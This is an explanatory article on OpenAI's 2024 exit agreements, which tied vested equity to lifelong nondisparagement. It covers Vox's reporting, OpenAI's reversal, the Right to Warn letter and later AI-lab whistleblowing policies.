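# The 2024 OpenAI exit agreements and the press as a channel for AI lab insiders

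## What OpenAI's exit agreements required

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a reporter at the news site Vox, revealed that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, told departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. Anyone who refused risked losing equity (a share in the company) that they had already earned, often worth millions of dollars. Within a week OpenAI said it would drop the promise and release most former staff from it. People who work at an AI lab see how it handles the risks of its own technology, and these agreements gave OpenAI's staff a large financial reason to keep quiet about that after they left.

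### How OpenAI paid its staff

Technology companies usually pay employees partly in salary and partly in equity. Employees earn the equity by staying at the company, a process called vesting. In the podcast episode *Reporting on tech with Kelsey Piper*, Patrick McKenzie describes a very common schedule in which nothing vests during the first year, a quarter of the grant vests on the first anniversary, and the rest vests monthly over the next three years. An engineer with a $1.2 million grant who leaves after two years has vested $600,000 and forfeits the other $600,000. Losing the unvested half is normal in the industry, but it would be very unusual for the company to take back the vested half. McKenzie compares vested equity to salary already in the employee's bank account, because the employee accepted it as pay, often in place of a higher salary, and has done the work.

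A nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business, and employees received profit participation units (PPUs) instead of ordinary shares. Piper told McKenzie that OpenAI's compensation agreements treated PPUs much as other technology companies treat equity, and that staff were encouraged to think of them that way. Many employees earned more in PPUs than in base salary.

PPUs were also hard to sell. Because OpenAI was private, its staff could turn units into cash only at a tender offer, a sale for which the company lines up the buyers. These sales were irregular, and OpenAI did not allow participants to discuss them. One planned for late 2023 would have valued the company at about $86 billion, according to Clark, Holmes and Victor, in *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*. Former staff can still have trouble selling. Andrew Ho, a researcher who left OpenAI in July 2026,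 told Roytburg (2026), in *'I'm just stuck'*, that he had about $700,000 in equity he could not sell until after the company's stock market listing and the waiting period that follows it.

### From a "general release" to a lifelong promise

The requirement began with the paperwork employees signed on joining. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI: Exodus* (2024), a commentary that collects the early documents and reactions, reproduces the clause. A departing employee had 60 days to deliver "a general release of claims", or their units would be "cancelled and reduced to zero". A separate clause dealt with unvested units, so this one put vested units at risk.

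In a general release, an employee ordinarily gives up the right to sue over things that have already happened. Someone who read the clause closely could reasonably have expected to sign only that. Piper wrote that no one she spoke to at OpenAI had given the line much thought.

The document departing employees received was much longer. Besides the waiver, it included a nondisparagement clause with no end date, a commitment to arbitrate disputes, a ban on soliciting (broadly, luring away the company's people or business) and a clause against "interfering" with OpenAI's business relationships. It also required the signer to keep the agreement secret. According to *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024), even acknowledging that the agreement existed violated it.

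OpenAI also shortened the time employees had to decide. Piper's second article, Vox's *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024), described two cases in which the termination documents expired after seven days, although the joining paperwork allowed 60. One employee asked for another week, and a company representative replied that the agreement "requires your signature within 7 days". Another asked for two more weeks and received a warning that not signing "could impact your equity". Mowshowitz's *OpenAI: Fallout* (2024) reports that someone who drafts such agreements for a living, and who had got in touch to defend OpenAI's conduct as mostly standard, called a seven-day limit highly unusual and said that 21 days was more typical. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI extended the deadline when people pushed back, but an employee facing it for the first time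 had no way to know that.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the equity provision dated from 2019. OpenAI had asked departing employees for nondisparagement promises since at least 2017, when it was still purely a nonprofit and had no equity to withhold.

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes two clauses of the exit agreement as causes for concern. One barred the signer from interfering with OpenAI's relationships with employees, founders, suppliers, vendors and investors. The other made anyone who broke the main promises liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur", with no upper limit. The post interprets the two clauses together as covering almost any act that harmed the company's finances or reputation, so a critical blog post could in principle cost its writer more than they owned.

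Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed one of these agreements, thought this much too broad. He believed the interference clause was meant to stop people from stealing OpenAI's business relationships. The post was updated to include his objection. The reply to him, from people who acknowledged they were not lawyers, was that contracts often use "interference" for anything that disrupts a business. The wording gives Hilton some support. The ban on disparagement applied to statements made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", which makes the most extreme readings less plausible, including Piper's suggestion that telling a friend a new OpenAI paper was poor might be a breach. But a person deciding whether to speak has to consider how OpenAI's lawyers might read the contract, and Hilton himself said its main effect depended on how constrained people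 felt.

### Two threats to the same money

OpenAI first threatened to cancel former employees' vested units if they did not sign. It changed its approach when one former employee declined to sign and found a lawyer. According to Vox, the later documents it sent him warned that without a signature he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events", which meant he would keep his units but have no way to sell them.

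For an employee, being shut out of every sale was nearly the same as losing vested equity, but OpenAI could shut someone out and still truthfully say that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. When Piper asked about this, a spokesperson said that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work". This covered people who joined competitors but left open what would happen to people who refused to sign.

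Both powers came from the incorporation documents of the holding company that managed OpenAI's equity. Sam Altman, the chief executive, signed these documents on 10 April 2023. They repeated the 60-day rule and allowed the company to reduce the vested equity of anyone it dismissed to zero, at its "sole and absolute discretion", and to decide who could take part in tender offers. Former employees who had signed the exit agreement therefore still needed OpenAI's permission to sell, and several told Piper they feared that the company would find another way to retaliate even if it gave up the first power.

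Companies often offer severance pay in return for a nondisparagement promise, and an employee who dislikes the terms can turn down the money. OpenAI instead offered to let departing employees keep vested equity they already had. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". Piper found similar behaviour at only one other major company, TikTok.

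### Nondisparagement and confidentiality

In much of the public discussion, "NDA" referred to the whole package, which blurred the difference between two promises. A confidentiality agreement protects non-public information, flattering or not, while a nondisparagement clause forbids criticism, even when it is based on public information.

If OpenAI publishes a safety policy and a former employee writes an essay calling it too weak, the essay doesn't breach confidentiality, because it draws only on a public document, but the nondisparagement clause could forbid it. If the same person reveals the result of an unpublished internal test, that breaks a confidentiality agreement, even if the model passed and the disclosure makes OpenAI look good.

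Dropping the nondisparagement clause could have only a limited effect, because confidentiality already blocked any criticism based on what a person saw inside the lab. A former OpenAI employee who had moved to METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, pointed out in the discussion under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that the clause therefore mattered only for criticism based on public facts. The commenter thought confidentiality was a bigger obstacle to open criticism than the nondisparagement clause, and named two others alongside it: labs' informal power over people who want to keep working with them, and researchers' wish to be seen as neutral experts.

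### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher to forecast AI progress. He resigned in April 2024, telling his team he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as its systems approached human-level intelligence. He refused to sign the exit agreement.

He told the New York Times, in an article republished by the NZ Herald (2024), that his vested equity was worth roughly $1.7 million, the vast majority of his net worth. He had earlier estimated online that the equity was at least 85% of his family's net worth, with the equity included in the total, though he said it was hard to value. If both figures are about right, the family had about $2 million with the equity and $300,000 without it.

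In return he kept the freedom to criticise OpenAI, though he said at the time that he was not yet sure what he would want to say. He remained under the confidentiality obligations he had accepted on joining, so he still could not describe everything he had seen.

Early reports said that Kokotajlo had given up his equity, but the New York Times wrote more cautiously that he had been prepared to forfeit it. OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's vested units. This is limited reassurance, because the company may never have had occasion to carry out its threat. A person close to the company told Piper that they knew of no one before Kokotajlo who had refused to sign.

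### Would the agreements have held up in court?

Several lawyers doubted that the agreements were enforceable. The fullest early argument came from a lawyer who posted *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees* on the Effective Altruism Forum and warned that they had no California licence and had not seen the contracts. Contract law generally requires each side to give something, called consideration, in exchange for what it gets. An employer can impose new terms on current staff because it offers continued employment in return. Vested PPUs already belonged to the employee, so letting the employee keep them was no new benefit. The lawyer also argued that people who had agreed to sign a "general release" in the ordinary sense had never agreed to a lifelong ban on criticism.

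The same post gave two ways the argument could fail. The paperwork employees signed when they joined might have defined "general release" more broadly than usual. Or OpenAI might have added a small benefit when the employee left, such as a promise not to disparage them, which could be enough because courts do not ask whether the two sides of a bargain are equal in value. The lawyer was more optimistic for people who had not yet signed than for those who had.

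OpenAI's public defence made its own contracts look weaker. The company now said that employees would have kept their equity whatever they did, which left it unclear what they had received in return for signing. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, raised this within days. *OpenAI: Exodus* records his point and another commenter's reply that a strong theoretical argument doesn't justify confidence about what a court will do, and that expense and risk deter people from finding out. The former employee at METR also received legal advice that the agreement was unlikely to be enforceable, but only well after signing it.

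US labour law offered another way to challenge the exit agreements. In *McLaren Macomb* (372 NLRB No. 58), a 2023 case about a hospital that had laid off staff, the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) held that merely offering a severance agreement with broad nondisparagement and confidentiality terms is unlawful, whether or not the employee signs, as the law firm Thompson Coburn (2026) explains. The ruling protects only non-supervisory employees, so a research manager may fall outside it. It rests on workers' right to discuss and improve their pay and working conditions. Revealing one's own exit terms fits that description fairly well, but warning that a future AI model could endanger the public fits it much less.

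The *McLaren Macomb* ruling may not last, either. A federal appeals court reviewed the hospital case in 2024 but declined to comment on the board's reasoning, the National Law Review reported. According to the law firm Franczek, the board kept the standard in April 2026 only because it lacked the three-member majority it traditionally needs to overturn precedent. Foley's *A New NLRB Roadmap for Reversing McLaren Macomb* (2026) describes how the board's general counsel, Crystal Carey, has since asked it to overrule the decision in another case.

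### Why silence was hard to read

When few of a company's hundreds of well-informed former employees criticize it, outsiders can infer that there may be little to criticize, but only if those employees are free to speak. The secrecy clause kept outsiders from learning that former OpenAI employees had promised not to criticize the company. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed. Its list of former staff included people who had moved to jobs in safety testing and AI policy, some of them in government, where the public relies on their judgement of companies like OpenAI.

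Hilton replied that people in such posts usually have good reasons of their own not to attack a particular company, and that some signers may never have noticed the clause. He may well be right about many of them, but an outsider still could not tell a satisfied former employee from a cautious official or someone afraid of losing a fortune.

After OpenAI began releasing former employees from the nondisparagement promise, one who received the release email wanted to say so publicly. The employee then realised that the promise to keep the agreement secret was apparently still in force, wrote back to OpenAI's human resources department to ask for permission, and got it.

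## How Vox reported the story and what OpenAI changed

Piper had heard years earlier that people leaving OpenAI had to sign a promise not to criticise it. She learned of the threat to their vested equity only when she looked into the rumour in 2024, and she told McKenzie that it shocked her.

### From rumour to documents

By spring 2024 there were public signs that former OpenAI staff were holding something back. William Saunders, a researcher on the superalignment team (the group studying how to control AI systems smarter than people), resigned on 15 February and mentioned it on LessWrong. According to *OpenAI Exodus*, when someone asked why he had quit, he replied "no comment". Kokotajlo left in April. In mid-May the superalignment team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, also resigned, and for several days Leike's only explanation was "I resigned." Former staff weren't talking,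 and Piper described people guessing that OpenAI had forced the two out or that they were protesting against some secret and dangerous project.

Piper then obtained the termination contract, which offered employees their own vested equity in return for signing. She knew the technology industry well enough to see that this broke a norm many people in it consider almost sacred.

The second agreement also surprised Piper. In it, OpenAI replaced its original threat to the former employee who had found a lawyer with a bar on selling his equity. Piper looked up the incorporation document that OpenAI cited as its authority to see who had signed it. All three signatures were Sam Altman's. She messaged her boss on a Sunday night to ask for a call.

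By then Piper was working from hundreds of pages. An OpenAI representative had assured one departing employee that the company was "just doing things by the book", so she asked four experts in employment and labour law whether that was true, as she explained in Vox.

Much of this evidence existed because a few former employees had insisted on communicating in writing. Piper read their correspondence with OpenAI's human resources staff, who had encouraged them to discuss the agreement by phone. The employees who ended up with the best record said they preferred email, listed the clauses they objected to, and offered to immediately sign a version without them. Piper told McKenzie that this paper trail later made it possible to reveal what was going on. McKenzie, who once worked in a technology company's communications department, pointed out that people lose access to their work email and chat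 when they leave, so the employer can end up with the only copy of those messages.

Before publishing, Piper wrote to OpenAI that she had a report that employees would lose vested equity unless they signed a secret nondisparagement agreement, and she asked to see the agreement. OpenAI did not reply.

### 17 to 23 May 2024

The first article appeared on Friday 17 May. OpenAI then sent Piper a statement that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. People close to the company told her this was a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality." The concession covered only cancellation. People who had already signed were still bound by their agreements, and OpenAI could still exclude former staff from equity sales.

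On Saturday Altman apologised on X. He acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, and said the company was already changing the paperwork. He also said that any former employee worried about an old agreement could contact him and he would fix it. This would release people one at a time, and each would have to tell the chief executive that they wanted to be free to criticise his company.

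The following Wednesday, 22 May, Altman, Kwon and the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, answered questions about the agreements at the weekly staff meeting, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). Vox published the second article, with the documents, the same day. That evening Vox added a much broader commitment from OpenAI to remove nondisparagement clauses from its standard exit paperwork and release former employees from existing ones, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", that is, unless OpenAI had also promised not to disparage the employee.

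On Thursday 23 May, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described the release as covering "a majority" of past employees. OpenAI also gave up enforcing the ban on soliciting, according to a CNBC report quoted in *OpenAI Fallout*. By early June it had withdrawn another clause, under which people could lose their vested equity if they were dismissed for "cause", which included breaching confidentiality. Hilton credited the company for this in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduced in *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn*.

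### Who was free to speak afterwards

Because of the exception for mutual agreements, OpenAI did not release some of the people whose criticism would have carried the most weight. Piper said that the exception applied to Sutskever and probably to the leaders of Anthropic, a rival lab founded by former OpenAI staff. The exception has an innocent explanation, since OpenAI could not cancel both sides' promises on its own. But nobody outside the company could tell how many mutual agreements there were.

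Piper found that people who had left OpenAI before 2019 did not reliably receive the email, although everyone she knew of who wrote to human resources got a release.

The emails also differed. Saunders quoted one in which OpenAI said it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement", which appeared to cover the whole document, including the secrecy clause. Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017, received one that released him only from the nondisparagement and non-solicitation terms. Neither form was as secure as a new contract. The original agreement required both sides to sign any changes, and Mowshowitz objected that a company can change its mind about what it intends. Hilton thought some legal ambiguity remained but that enforcing one of these agreements would have looked extremely bad for OpenAI, which was a real deterrent after a public apology.

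The sharpest disagreement was over how many former employees OpenAI had released. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed. Only five of them had publicly reported being released, and the post concluded that OpenAI had probably not written to everyone. Piper replied in the comments that she was "quite confident" the release was wide. Around half a dozen former employees she had spoken to before the change had all told her afterwards that they had been released, and she could see nothing they had in common that would have let OpenAI pick them out. Many others had since confirmed the release. She had heard from no one who had been refused, and she thought such a person would probably have contacted her anonymously.

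Her critics answered that people who were still bound could not say so. They said they were mainly worried about a few people in senior policy and safety-testing jobs. Piper's evidence is good on the general question. The number of public statements, five, reflects how many people wanted to make one, and Hilton listed several reasons not to, including not wanting to be associated with a controversy. Her evidence is weaker on the people in senior jobs, because OpenAI could have left out a handful of people without any of her contacts noticing.

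### Access to sales

In the second article, Piper also asked OpenAI to promise never to bar anyone from selling equity for criticising the company or refusing to sign. A former employee emailed OpenAI with much the same question in late May and was still waiting for an answer when CNBC reported on it in June.

Former employees already had worse terms for selling their units than current employees. They typically sold months later, and in at least two tender offers they could sell no more than $2 million each, while current employees could sell $10 million. CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) describes a document from mid-June that gave both groups the same limit and let former employees who had joined competitors take part. OpenAI also promised not to use a clause that let it buy back a former employee's units at "fair market value" at any time. The clause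 had alarmed people because they had to send the US tax authority a form each time they received units, stating that the units' fair market value was $0.

Current staff still had priority if people wanted to sell more equity than investors had agreed to buy. CNBC reported no explicit promise to protect critics or people who had refused to sign. The document also did not specify whether former staff could join the rounds in which employees donated equity to charity and gained tax advantages.

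The new rules applied in December 2024, when the Japanese investor SoftBank offered to buy up to $1.6 billion of stock. Goldman (2024), in *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees are about to get a huge*, reported that about 400 current and former employees could take part. Each could sell up to $10 million, but the eligible stock was worth $2 billion, so up to $400 million might go unsold. Former employees would bear any shortfall, with a guarantee of only $2 million each. That amount had been their maximum under the old rules, so the change was a large improvement, though they still depended on OpenAI to set the rules for each sale.

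### Would OpenAI have fixed it anyway?

OpenAI's leaders said they had found the problem before Vox did. Kwon told staff that "the team did catch this ~month ago", and Altman gave a similar date in his apology. If so, the articles may have done little more than speed up a correction already under way.

The documents make OpenAI's account hard to accept in full. *OpenAI Fallout* reports that the company said it noticed the problem in February and started updating the paperwork in April. Yet exit documents dated 29 April and signed by Lightcap still contained the lifelong nondisparagement clause and the secrecy clause. That same spring, an OpenAI representative was still holding a departing employee to the seven-day deadline. When Piper asked for comment, OpenAI could also easily have mentioned that a correction was coming.

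OpenAI may well have been revising its forms. Kwon's "month ago" falls at about the time Kokotajlo refused to sign, which would have given the company a reason to review them. But new forms would have helped only people who had not yet left. OpenAI offered to release those who had already signed only after the first article, and began releasing them without being asked only after the second. In a statement on 4 June, Kokotajlo welcomed the promised changes but said OpenAI had changed course only under public pressure, and the dates support him on the release of former staff.

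### What Altman knew

In his apology, Altman wrote of the equity provision, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Four days later, Vox published the incorporation documents he had signed in April 2023. Other executives had signed documents more directly tied to the threat. In a signed letter, Kwon and Diane Yoon, then the vice president in charge of personnel, told departing staff they were "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep vested units. Lightcap had signed the agreement with the nondisparagement clause.

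Gizmodo reported that the documents suggested Altman knew about the clauses, but they don't prove it. Chief executives sign long legal documents without reading them closely, and he could have approved a power without knowing that human resources staff were using it to keep departing employees silent. Mowshowitz found this implausible because he thought lawyers wouldn't have added such an unusual clause without asking. When Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses had got into the documents without Altman's knowledge, Kwon apologized but didn't answer the question. Kwon's position is harder to defend than Altman's because he had signed a letter that stated the condition in one plain sentence.

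In April 2025, twelve former employees asked to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he had helped to found and was suing for abandoning its nonprofit mission. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, attached a declaration saying that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the exit agreements and how involved he was in them. According to Futurism, Markov said that Altman denied knowledge at an all-hands meeting immediately before Vox published the signed documents. That matches the staff meeting of 22 May.

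Markov's declaration is useful evidence of what Altman told his staff. To judge whether Altman knew he was saying something false, Markov relied on the same signatures everyone else had seen. He had interests on both sides. He worked at Anthropic, a competitor, but he told Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*, that much of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. The judge refused to accept the brief and made no finding on whether Markov was right. In her order, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied in Musk v*, she said that the brief contained factual assertions and did not help with the legal issues then before the court.

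Altman's honesty became a theme of the trial in May 2026. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that by the autumn of 2023 he was "not always" candid with her, Futurism (2026) reported. Jurors also watched recorded testimony from a former board member who had voted to remove him over a perceived pattern of deception, according to *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026). This testimony makes an unsupported denial from Altman harder to trust, but it doesn't show what he had read in April 2023.

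### Why the story worked

The documents made Vox's reporting harder to rebut than testimony alone could have. OpenAI first said that it had never cancelled anyone's equity. That may have been entirely true, and it might have been enough to answer the accounts of anonymous former employees, but it was a weak answer to a letter that threatened cancellation. Once Vox had published the documents, readers could also check Piper's interpretation.

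The subject also helped the story, because anyone who has had a job can understand an employer threatening to take back pay, while judging a leaked safety test requires technical knowledge and some view of how dangerous AI is. The contract also contained no research secrets, so OpenAI could not plausibly argue that publishing it helped competitors or endangered the public.

OpenAI could have ignored outside critics for some time, but it needed its current employees to keep working there, and all of them would face the same paperwork when they left. Piper's sources told her the first article caused a firestorm inside the company. One person who resigned soon afterwards wrote on OpenAI's internal chat that, after hearing the leadership's responses, "my trust in them has been completely broken". Piper thought the story would not have had the same impact without the threat to vested equity.

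Piper was also well placed to receive the story. She had covered OpenAI since 2018 and had interviewed its co-founders Sutskever and Greg Brockman in 2019. She took the company's talk of transforming the world seriously, though many journalists she knew dismissed it as ordinary hype. She told McKenzie that taking it seriously led her to watch OpenAI more closely. A former employee worried about AI could expect her to understand the concern and the contract. She had also publicly objected to journalists setting out to find fault with technology companies, and when OpenAI announced the wider release, she called it "a huge step forward".

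Critics could also hold some of this against her. Grants funded Future Perfect, the section of Vox she wrote for, and she said this let it choose subjects more for their importance than for their audience. But grants also give readers a reason to ask who the funders are and what they hope to see covered. Piper described her early writing as inspired by effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common. Future Perfect had also put Leike on its annual list of admired people the year before he resigned. Her articles mix reporting with opinion, and the second one calls Altman's apology "hollow". A sceptical reader has grounds to discount her opinions, but the central facts do not depend on them. Altman confirmed the equity provision within about a day, and the rest is in the company's own documents.

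### What still holds critics back

Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI employee and METR's head of research, considered confidentiality a bigger obstacle than the nondisparagement clause. She was among those OpenAI released from the clause. As far as she could recall, fear of a financial penalty never affected her decisions, and she had assumed that the clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. The clause probably influenced her indirectly, because she wanted a reputation for keeping her agreements so that labs would trust her with confidential information.

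Barnes had sold all her OpenAI equity in 2023 to avoid a conflict of interest with METR's work, so her experience is a poor guide to the position of someone whose family still has most of its wealth in the company. But she also described informal ways labs can restrain critics, whether or not they hold equity. A lab can lose interest in a joint research project with a critic or become stricter about what it shares. It can also fire the critic's friends who still work there, or tell its staff untrue things about the critic. A lab can do all of this without a contract, and OpenAI's concessions in May 2024 did not address it.

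She wanted labs to clearly protect employees who report safety concerns, even when that means disclosing confidential information. She also liked an idea she credited to Paul Christiano, another former OpenAI researcher. A lab would mark certain public commitments as open to challenge by its staff. For example, if a lab promised to pause development at some level of capability until it had a particular safeguard, employees who knew of a problem could anonymously add a caveat, which the lab would have to display beside the promise.

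## The Right to Warn letter

Thirteen current and former employees of AI labs published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, on 4 June 2024, twelve days after OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity. Four worked at OpenAI and seven were former OpenAI employees. The other two were Neel Nanda, who worked at Google DeepMind and had previously worked at Anthropic, and Ramana Kumar, a former Google DeepMind employee.

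The seven named signatories were Nanda, Kumar and five former OpenAI employees (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler). The six anonymous signatories included all four who worked at OpenAI at the time. Kokotajlo said those four feared retaliation. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, all prominent AI researchers, endorsed the letter.

The New York Times ran an article about the group the same day, and the NZ Herald republished it. The article included interviews and made a few specific allegations, while the letter made none. Lawrence Lessig, a well-known lawyer who had advised the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, represented the group for free.

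### Risks that break no law

The signatories wrote that labs know things outsiders don't, such as what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work. Labs had only weak obligations to share some of this with governments, and none to share it with the public. Employees could have shared it instead, but their confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the company, which might itself be ignoring the problem.

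Ordinary whistleblower law offered little help because it focuses on illegal activity, such as falsifying accounts. If no law required a lab to run safety tests, an engineer who thinks the lab rushed them may have nothing illegal to report.

Hilton's example was OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's voluntary policy on dangerous capabilities. He thought it was well drafted but worried that commercial pressure would leave staff too little time to carry it out. An employee who saw OpenAI break the policy could report it only to OpenAI. In *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn*, Mowshowitz pointed out that safety regulation would widen the right to report, because breaking a safety rule would then be illegal.

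### What the signatories asked for

The Right to Warn letter first asked labs not to make or enforce any agreement forbidding criticism about risk, and not to punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit". This went further than OpenAI's promises in May, because it would stop a lab from excluding a critic from a tender offer as well as from cancelling equity, and it made no exception for mutual agreements. But a lab could still forbid criticism unrelated to risk.

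Second, the signatories asked for an anonymous process for current and former employees to raise concerns with the company's board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. They wanted the anonymity to be verifiable, so that staff would not have to take the company's word for it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's account of his dismissal suggests why staff might want this. OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner, a superalignment researcher, in April 2024. He said that he had sent the board a memo about poor security after a serious incident, and that human resources gave him an official warning for it. He also said the company told him the memo was why it was firing him rather than warning him again. OpenAI's main stated reason was that he had leaked information. Only Aschenbrenner's side is public in this much detail, though Mowshowitz had seen no denial more than a week after Aschenbrenner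 gave his account.

The third request was for a culture of open criticism, in which employees could raise concerns with the public as well as with the board, regulators or independent experts, as long as they protected trade secrets. Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, thought lab staff already had most of this. He wrote that people worried about AI risk talked about it in public all the time, with the support of lab leaders, and that the only restriction was on sharing confidential information. Mowshowitz doubted that this was the only limit, because he had noticed that current OpenAI employees never seemed able to publicly express views close to his own.

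### Going public with confidential information

The fourth request is the most relevant to the press. The signatories asked labs not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed". They accepted that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that once a lab had an adequate process for raising concerns anonymously, employees should try it first. Until then, they argued, employees should be free to go straight to the public.

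Suppose a lab's tests show that a new model would help someone make a biological weapon, and the lab releases it anyway. An employee who had reported the problem through the proper process without result could give the test results to a reporter, and the lab would have promised not to punish them for it. The promise would not cover disclosing training methods that the public didn't need to know to understand the danger.

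The letter is less clear about test results that contain a trade secret. The signatories attached their condition about trade secrets to the request for open criticism but not to this request, which mentions only "confidential information". A lab could argue that the condition still applied, and an employee could argue that it didn't because this request was meant for emergencies.

Achiam thought the request would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose whatever they judged necessary. He agreed that whistleblower protections had to exist, but would have limited the letter to discussing risk without confidential material. The wording supports part of his objection, because the signatories named nobody other than the employee to decide whether the internal process was adequate, whether it had failed and how much the public needed to know. Employees whose managers have heard them out and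 disagreed can easily feel that the process has failed, and they cannot undo a disclosure made on that basis.

Achiam also predicted that product teams would stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues had sought her view before launches, knowing she might delay them, because they trusted her to be reasonable. This is a good answer for objections raised inside the company, but the same colleagues might be much less welcoming to someone who could take the argument to a newspaper.

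Saunders and Ziegler said the purpose was to get labs to create a process that people would actually use. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI was unlikely to create one unless it faced consequences for failing to, but he still thought the request went too far. He also doubted that any promise not to retaliate would be credible. At a minimum, he wanted labs not to sue or blacklist people who sounded the alarm. Beyond that, he thought an employee who saw a grave enough danger should break the rules and accept the consequences. His approach would discourage careless leaks, but it would also discourage warnings from people who were right and could not afford to lose their jobs.

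### "Thin" allegations

*What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, published the same day in the technology newsletter Platformer, warned that anyone hoping for "jaw-dropping allegations" would probably be disappointed. It found only one specific complaint from Kokotajlo in the New York Times article. He said that in 2022 Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, had begun testing a version of Bing in India that some OpenAI employees believed used the then-unreleased GPT-4. He had heard that Microsoft did this without approval from the two companies' joint safety board, and that the board did nothing to stop a wider release when it found out. Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw replied that the tests had not used any OpenAI model.

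Microsoft later confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, after the New Yorker described the same test in an April 2026 investigation, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. For almost two years, readers had only a former employee's second-hand account and Microsoft's flat denial. An internal document might have settled the matter in June 2024.

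Platformer suggested that the allegations were thin because confidentiality agreements kept the signatories from saying more. This is plausible, since even Kokotajlo still had confidentiality obligations. But Platformer also complained that open letters like this one contain little about what safe development would look like in practice, and the signatories could have written about that without inside information.

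Some signatories also had no allegation to make. Nanda said he had nothing to warn about at his current or former employers. He signed because he thought any lab trying to build such a consequential technology had to earn the public's trust, and he wanted to show that the letter was not only about OpenAI.

### OpenAI's reply and Saunders's testimony

OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, told the New York Times that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". She also pointed to the company's anonymous integrity hotline. Her statement did not commit OpenAI to any of the four requests. Google declined to comment.

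On 17 September 2024, Saunders testified before a Senate subcommittee on technology and the law and attached the letter to his statement. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, Saunders (2024) made a more concrete allegation than the letter had. He said that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers get around its access controls and steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He gave no dates or technical details, so outsiders could not check the claim, but it fits Aschenbrenner's complaint about security.

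Saunders also said that OpenAI had repeatedly put product releases ahead of rigorous testing, and that the company might miss a dangerous capability in a future model. He told the senators that if they wanted to hear from insiders, they needed to provide a clear point of contact and legal protection. He asked them to require outside testing of AI systems before and after release, with the results shared.

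### What the labs promise now

In October 2024, OpenAI became the first leading AI company to publish its internal policy on raising concerns, according to *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies. OpenAI replaced the three-page policy with a much fuller one in January 2026. Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published theirs when AIWI checked in January 2026, which makes it hard to judge them against the Right to Warn letter. The Information reported that when AIWI campaigned for publication, a company AIWI did not name sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

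Anthropic comes close to what the signatories wanted on nondisparagement. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a framework for managing catastrophic risks, promises that no nondisparagement clause will stop current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause exists. Co-founder Sam McCandlish has said that Anthropic never tied nondisparagement agreements to vested equity, though it would continue to honour mutual ones. OpenAI has dropped its own clause, but the main text of its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) contains no similar promise.

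Both companies partly meet the request for anonymous reporting. OpenAI says it cannot access data that would identify anonymous users of its Integrity Line. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* had criticised OpenAI for running its reporting channels through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. The compliance team now manages the line and can pass safety concerns to senior leaders or a board committee. Employees may also go to regulators or Congress without telling OpenAI first. But the policy covers people who work for OpenAI and extends protection to former employees only in its European Union appendix. AIWI also found no direct route to the board committee for someone who disagrees with the outcome.

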